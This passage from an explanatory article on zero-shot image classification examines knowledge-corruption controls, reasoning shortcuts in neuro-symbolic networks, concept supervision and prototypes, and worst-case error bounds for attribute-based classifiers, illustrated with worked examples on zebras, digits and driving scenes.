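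Neither remedy is practical for a model such as CLIP. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) notes that developers of vision-language models tend not to disclose all their training data, so it is usually impossible to identify leaked images. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) concludes that one can hardly call anything zero-shot in such settings.

### Corrupting the knowledge on purpose

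Even a corrected benchmark cannot show whether a gain came from the facts. One test is to keep the method and replace the facts with wrong ones, but the replacement should leave the method's other information intact. Besides random edges, Wang and colleagues tried a graph that connects every class only to one central node, and GCNZ scored 1.1%, about the same as guessing. Both controls remove most of the word vectors' information as well as the graph's.

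Jiao and colleagues included a cleaner comparison, a network that predicts the same classifier weights from the same word vectors but has no graph. It recognised none of the unseen images, while the network with the graph recognised 0.83%. The graph helped, but less than switching to the plain embedding did. The random links in the few-shot experiments with KGTN are still the better control.

Rewiring can also preserve more of a graph's shape. *The Mechanism Matters* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, describes a method that repeatedly swaps the endpoints of two edges. For example, "zebra is an ungulate" and "tiger is a carnivore" become "zebra is a carnivore" and "tiger is an ungulate". This changes the facts but keeps the number of edges at each node the same. The same swap would suit hierarchy rules such as FLPN's, whose published ablation does not include a version with wrong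 groups.

In *When Semantics Saturate or Emerge*, Liu, Deng and Shao (2026) shuffled detailed text descriptions among five classes so that each class received another class's description. They used CLIP on satellite images, plant diseases, skin lesions and chest X-rays, with one or five labelled examples per class. Correct descriptions clearly beat shuffled ones on the first three datasets, both before and after training on the examples. On the X-rays, the difference after training was not significant.

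A shuffled description contains wrong facts, so that gap includes the harm they do. Comparing correct descriptions with plain class names gives a better estimate of what the descriptions add. On satellite images and plant diseases, they added 8 to 22 points before training but only 0.7 to 3.0 afterwards. On skin lesions, they slightly lowered accuracy before training and added 3 to 4 points afterwards. Liu and colleagues used the same examples, test images and random numbers for both versions, over hundreds of small tasks, so even the small differences are fairly reliable.

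Xu, Sandoval-Castañeda and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Taxonomic Generalization in (Vision-) Language Models*, connected an image encoder trained without text to a language model. They trained the combined model to recognise 1,216 specific categories, such as "parrot", without labelling any image "bird". It could still tell above chance whether a new photograph showed a bird, so it must have used what the language model had learned from text. The model kept this ability when the images were shuffled so that "cardinal" went with pictures of eagles and "parrot" with pictures of pheasants, but lost it when the names went with unrelated things, such as hummus and bandages. The language model was the same in both cases, so the fact that a cardinal is a bird helped only when the pictures assigned to bird names looked alike.

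Repeating the training with new random seeds accounts for another source of error, but not for the choice of unseen classes, because every run tests the same ones. AWA2 has only ten unseen classes, so raising the accuracy on one of them from 40% to 60% adds 2 points to the average, as much as many published gains. *Semantic-Inductive Attribute Selection for Zero-Shot Learning* (2025) describes a form of cross-validation that divides the seen classes into groups and treats each group as unseen in turn. On AWA2, this would test a rule on forty animals instead of ten and show whether it helps most of them or just one or two.

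## Why can a network obey the rules and still mislabel a new class?

A network can satisfy every rule on its training images and still mislabel a new class, because a detector named "hooves" may have learned something else that fits the training labels equally well. Suppose the seen classes are horse, which has hooves and no stripes, and tiger, which has stripes and no hooves. A network could compute its hooves score as 1 minus its stripes score. Horses then score 1 for hooves and tigers score 0, so every label is right and the rule "an animal with hooves and no stripes is a horse" holds. On a photograph of a zebra, the network detects stripes, outputs 0 for hooves and labels the animal a tiger.

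The rule "a zebra has hooves" would not prevent this mislabeling. The network never predicts "zebra", so the rule's premise is always false and the rule is automatically satisfied.

Adding seals, which have neither stripes nor hooves, rules out this mistake. If the network used "hooves" to mean "not striped", it would classify seals as having hooves and label them horses. But another wrong definition still fits all three seen classes.

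| Animal | Stripes | Hooves | "Not striped" | "Hooves and not striped" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| horse | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tiger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| seal | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| zebra (unseen) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Even a very simple detector can learn the definition in the last column. It adds 1 for hooves, subtracts 1 for stripes and answers yes if the result is above 0.5. Horses score 1, tigers −1 and seals 0, so the detector answers correctly for all three. Zebras also score 0, so they are mislabeled as tigers again. Only a training animal with both stripes and hooves would show whether the definition is right, but then the zebra's combination would no longer be new.

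### Counting the mappings that fit

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, call such a solution a reasoning shortcut. In their definition, g is the true list of concepts in an image, such as (1, 1) for stripes and hooves. A mapping α turns g into the list that the network outputs, and the knowledge β turns a list of concepts into a label. A mapping is a shortcut if it changes at least one list and still gives the right label for every list in the training data:

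number of shortcuts = Σ [β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in training] − 1

The sum covers all the mappings the network can learn, the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the −1 removes the intended mapping.

Two attributes have four combinations, and a mapping can send each combination to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible mappings. The labels for horses and tigers fix where two combinations go, which leaves 4 × 4 = 16 mappings. One of these is correct and the other 15 are shortcuts. Adding labels for seals fixes a third combination and leaves 4 mappings, 3 of which are shortcuts.

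The number of shortcuts also depends on what the network can learn. If the hooves detector received only the animal's feet and the stripes detector only its coat, training on horses and tigers alone would leave no shortcuts. For this reason, Marconato and colleagues recommend processing each object separately, but it is harder to separate the attributes of one animal in a photograph.

If every class has its own description, an unseen class's combination of attributes never occurs in training, so the count is never zero for a network that can learn any mapping. Zero-shot learning has to rely on limits to what the detectors learn, which may come from the architecture, the pretraining or the number of seen classes. In AWA2, for example, a wrong definition of "hooves" has to agree with the attribute table for forty seen animals, which rules out many simple wrong definitions.

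Shortcuts can also occur when every combination is in the training data. In a driving example from the same paper, a car must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. Three of the four combinations mean "stop", and the network can mistake any of these three for another without changing the label. This gives 3³ = 27 mappings that fit the labels, of which 26 are shortcuts. In one shortcut, the network reports every pedestrian as a red light. More photographs would not help, because the label is "stop" for both a pedestrian and a red light.

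Marconato and colleagues prove that when the count is zero, a network that fits the labels perfectly must have the right concepts. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, that an image determines its concepts, and that the concepts determine the label. It also requires that hedging between two combinations of concepts with different labels always reduces certainty about the label. Semantic loss meets this requirement, as do Logic Tensor Networks with suitable fuzzy operators.

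### Symmetries in the rules

*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) explains shortcuts as symmetries, which are ways to swap concepts while keeping all the rules true. In its example, a network must assign each of the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3 to one of four outputs. The only rules are that outputs one and four add up to 3, and that outputs two and three do as well.

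The first output can be any of the four digits, and that choice determines the fourth output. The second output can then be either of the two remaining digits, so 4 × 2 = 8 assignments satisfy the rules, and seven of them are shortcuts. Labelling the first output as 0 leaves two assignments, and labelling the second output as well leaves one.

Checking whether any two concepts can be swapped does not find every shortcut. For example, if three outputs must each be one more than the last, counting 0 as the successor of 2, then (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy the rules. A check of pairs misses these shortcuts because they rotate all three digits, and swapping only two breaks a rule. Takemura and colleagues therefore use a logic solver to search for every assignment that fits. They prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so there is probably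 no method that is fast for every large set of rules.

An attribute table has the same kind of symmetry when two attributes have identical values for all seen classes. Suppose every seen animal with hooves also grazes, and no other seen animal does. Swapping the detectors for "hooves" and "grazes" would then leave the training loss unchanged. With the detectors swapped, the network would classify an unseen pig, which has hooves but doesn't graze, as a grazing animal without hooves.

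### Rules that hold for the wrong reason

Takemura and Inoue distinguish two failures. A network may satisfy a rule trivially, for example by avoiding its premise, or satisfy it with the wrong concepts. The experiment with hidden sixes, described in the section on loss terms, tests for trivial satisfaction. When the team hid the nines instead, their matrix method recognised 65.6% of them, compared with 92.3% of the sixes. On USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, the best recognition rates were 56.6% for hidden sixes and 19.4% for hidden nines.

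MNIST-Half tests whether a network has learned the wrong concepts. Its training set contains only the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. A network can get all four right by reading 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 to the training set leaves only the correct reading. The table shows how many of the digits from 0 to 4 each system then read correctly. DeepProbLog combines a neural network with probabilistic logic programming.

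| System | Four sums | With 0 + 2 = 2 | With 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP | 41.1% | 97.4% | 99.3% |
| Matrix method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| Semantic loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| Logic Tensor Network | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The 41.1% score fits a reasoning shortcut, because zeros and ones make up about 41% of these test digits and a network that read only those two correctly would get that score. The lower scores probably have another cause. A network that gave every image the same label would score about 19%, but it would also get most of the training sums wrong. The middle column shows that training may not find the correct solution even when there is only one.

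A shortcut can lead to errors when the task changes. The network that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3 gets every training sum right. But it correctly adds only 8 of the 25 ordered pairs of digits from 0 to 4, or 32%. For example, it computes 3 + 4 as 5. Accuracy on new images of the four training sums would not reveal these errors.

### More tasks, more labels or a few good examples

Training on several tasks together removes shortcuts that fit only one of them. Marconato and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learns from 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network could read the image of a 4 as any digit, which determines how it reads the 5, and the image of a 3 as anything from 0 to 5, which determines how it reads the 2. This allows 10 × 6 = 60 mappings from images to digits. Training on the products as well, 20 and 6, leaves four mappings, not just the intended one as they write,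 because a sum and a product identify two digits but not their order. The network could still swap 4 with 5, or 2 with 3. Adding an example with 4 and 3, with sum 7 and product 12, would leave only the intended mapping.

Labelling the concepts directly is the most obvious remedy, but labelling only some of them can fail. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025) tested this on MNIST-EvenOdd, a digit-addition task from rsbench, a collection designed to expose reasoning shortcuts. The training set contains only some of the possible digit pairs. DeepProbLog had a concept F1 score of 1% when every image of a 4 or a 9 was labelled. Adding a loss term that spreads predictions across all the digits raised the score to 96%. The same labels and loss term gave 98% with a Logic Tensor Network but only 31% with semantic loss.

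The proposed method needs far fewer labels. It computes a prototype for each concept from a handful of labelled images and scores new images by their distance to each prototype. Training applies the rules through these distances, so when an image violates a rule, its representation moves mainly towards or away from the prototypes it already resembles.

The table gives concept F1 scores in percent. The shape task, Kand-Logic, is to find patterns in coloured shapes. The digit and shape tasks had one labelled image per concept, and the driving task had 126 labelled images. In the fourth column, an ordinary network first trains on the labelled images, plus more than 150 altered copies of them for digits and shapes.

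| Task | System | No concept labels | Pretrained on labelled images | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logic Tensor Network | 5 | 39 | 95 |
| Digits | Semantic loss | 4 | 42 | 98 |
| Digits | DeepProbLog | 4 | 55 | 96 |
| Shapes | Logic Tensor Network | 22 | 90 | 90 |
| Shapes | Semantic loss | 20 | 90 | 92 |
| Shapes | DeepProbLog | 25 | 91 | 94 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog | 8 | 5 | 16 |

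The pretrained networks had the same labels, so comparing against them separates the effect of the prototypes from that of the labels. On shapes, the labels account for nearly all of the gain, while on digits, prototypes add 41 to 56 points. On driving scenes, prototypes add 8 points, which is less than the standard deviation of either result (13 and 15 points). The evidence is clearer that prototypes reduced the network's merging of different driving concepts, since a measure of this merging fell from 0.82 to 0.35.

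The benefit fell sharply when some concepts had no labelled image. On shapes, DeepProbLog scored 94% with an example of every concept, 65% with one concept missing and 42% with two missing.

Prototypes would not necessarily prevent the network from mislabelling the zebra. If a horse is the labelled example of "hooves" and a tiger is the labelled example of "no hooves", the two also differ in stripes, so the network could learn "not striped" in place of "hooves". The examples have to separate the two attributes, as a close-up of a hoof would.

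Another option is to warn the user. Marconato and colleagues describe *bears*, a method that trains a group of networks to fit the same labels with different concepts. Five to ten networks are usually enough. The group's confidence drops where their outputs differ. On a zebra photograph, one network might output "tiger" and another "horse", which would at least show that neither answer is reliable.

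### Do these results apply to animals and birds?

Most experiments on reasoning shortcuts use digits, simple shapes or driving scenes. Takemura and Inoue say it remains to be seen whether their findings hold for real-world images. In an overview, Marconato and colleagues describe how researchers tested four remedies, including concept labels and prototypes, on driving scenes, and none prevented all the shortcuts.

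The supervision also differs. In most shortcut experiments, the network receives labels only for a sum or an action, not for its concepts. In AWA2, every training image comes with 85 attribute values, copied from the row for its class. These values make it much harder to confuse concepts on seen classes, but they don't determine how the detectors respond to a new combination of attributes. The definition of a shortcut therefore applies to zero-shot learning, but the failure rates from the digit experiments don't.

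The hidden-digit experiments come closest to testing an unseen class directly, but their networks trained on unlabelled images of the hidden digit. None of the shortcut experiments described here uses AWA2, CUB or SUN. A suitable test would run attribute detectors on unseen classes and compare their accuracy on familiar and new combinations of attributes. The aPascal/aYahoo dataset would suit this test because people annotated its images individually.

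### Failures that correct concepts would not cure

Even with perfect attribute detectors, a network can still mislabel an image if the knowledge is wrong for that image. A zebra with almost no stripes correctly gets a low score for stripes, so it matches "horse" better than "zebra" in the attribute table. Rules with exceptions need some tolerance. Soft label relations provide it, and FLPN tries to provide it by masking attributes.

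Stating the exception as a rule helps only if the concepts are right. Marconato and colleagues add an exception to their driving example that lets the car go in an emergency if there are no pedestrians on the road. This keeps an ambulance with correct concepts from waiting at every red light, but an ambulance whose network labels pedestrians as red lights would drive towards people.

A class can also have an attribute that a photograph doesn't show, such as "eats fish" for a seal asleep on a beach. When a detector correctly finds no fish, its output counts as evidence against "seal". The theorem about correct concepts doesn't apply here because it assumes that an image determines its concepts.

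Finally, two classes may have the same description. *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes* (Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, 2009) describes animals with five yes-or-no questions about whether the animal has fur, has a tail, breathes underwater, eats meat and moves slowly. A dog is coded as (1, 1, 0, 1, 0), and a cat would get the same code. With only these attributes, no method can do better than guess between them.

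### How many attribute mistakes are too many?

Palatucci and colleagues assume that every class has a different description and that the network picks the class whose description has the fewest mismatches. The number of mistakes it can tolerate then depends on how far apart the descriptions are. A dog differs from a shark, (0, 1, 1, 1, 0), on two questions and from a tortoise, (0, 1, 0, 0, 1), on three. Suppose each detector is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. Shown a dog, the network chooses dog over tortoise unless at least two of the three relevant detectors fail, so it is right 97% of the time. Between dog and shark, one mistake on the two relevant questions produces a tie. If ties are broken at random, the network is right 90% of the time.

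Their guarantee for a new class multiplies three probabilities:

(1 − δ)ᵖ × P(at most τ mistakes) × (1 − γ)

Here p is the number of attributes and τ is the number of mistakes allowed. δ is the chance that a given detector's error rate stays above τ/p after training, and γ is the chance that a wrong class is nearest even when the detectors make at most τ mistakes. With five attributes, one allowed mistake, δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.05, the result is 0.951 × 0.737 × 0.95 = 0.67.

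For photographs, this guarantee requires an unrealistic amount of training data. With 2,048 image features, the formula requires several hundred thousand labelled images, but AWA2 has 37,322. The guarantee also assumes that detectors are as accurate on new classes as on the classes they trained on. The hooves detector in the opening example violates this assumption because it is right about every horse and tiger but wrong about every zebra.

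The paper's own experiment used brain scans of people thinking about words. The system had to choose between two words that were both missing from its training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. It was right 80.9% of the time when people had described the words by answering 218 questions, and 69.7% when the descriptions came from word counts in text.

### The limit for perfect detectors

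Mazzetto, Menghini and colleagues (2022), in *Tight Lower Bounds on Worst-Case Guarantees for Zero-Shot Learning with Attributes*, separate errors in detecting attributes on new classes from errors caused by the class descriptions. Without strong assumptions, the detection errors can be arbitrarily large. To measure the errors caused by descriptions, they assume perfect detectors and treat each entry in the attribute table as the share of a class's images that show the attribute, so "eats fish" might be 0.1 for seals instead of 1.

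A table of how often each class shows each attribute still doesn't record which attributes occur together. In the paper's example, two equally common classes each show attribute A in half of their images and attribute B in half. If one class always shows both or neither, and the other always shows exactly one, counting the attributes in an image always identifies its class. If both classes always show both or neither, the attributes can't distinguish them and the error is 50%. The table is the same in both cases, so no method that relies only on it can guarantee an error below 50%.

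The general bound is the error of the best possible classifier under the least favourable correlations that fit the table. For two equally common classes, it works out as

(1 − largest difference between the classes on any one attribute) / 2

If 90% of zebra photographs and 20% of horse photographs show stripes, the bound is (1 − 0.7)/2 = 15%. Adding "striped mane" with the same percentages doesn't lower the bound, because the two attributes might always appear together. If they occurred independently within each class, the error would fall to 11.5%.

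The bound is zero when every entry in the table is yes or no and no two classes have the same description. For many attributes, though, yes-or-no entries don't describe the photographs accurately. Graded entries are more realistic, but the exact bound for many classes is hard to compute because the number of variables doubles with each added attribute.

Mazzetto and colleagues also compared the bound with the errors of popular zero-shot methods on benchmark datasets. They found that the bound can help predict how these methods behave, including which classes they are likely to confuse.
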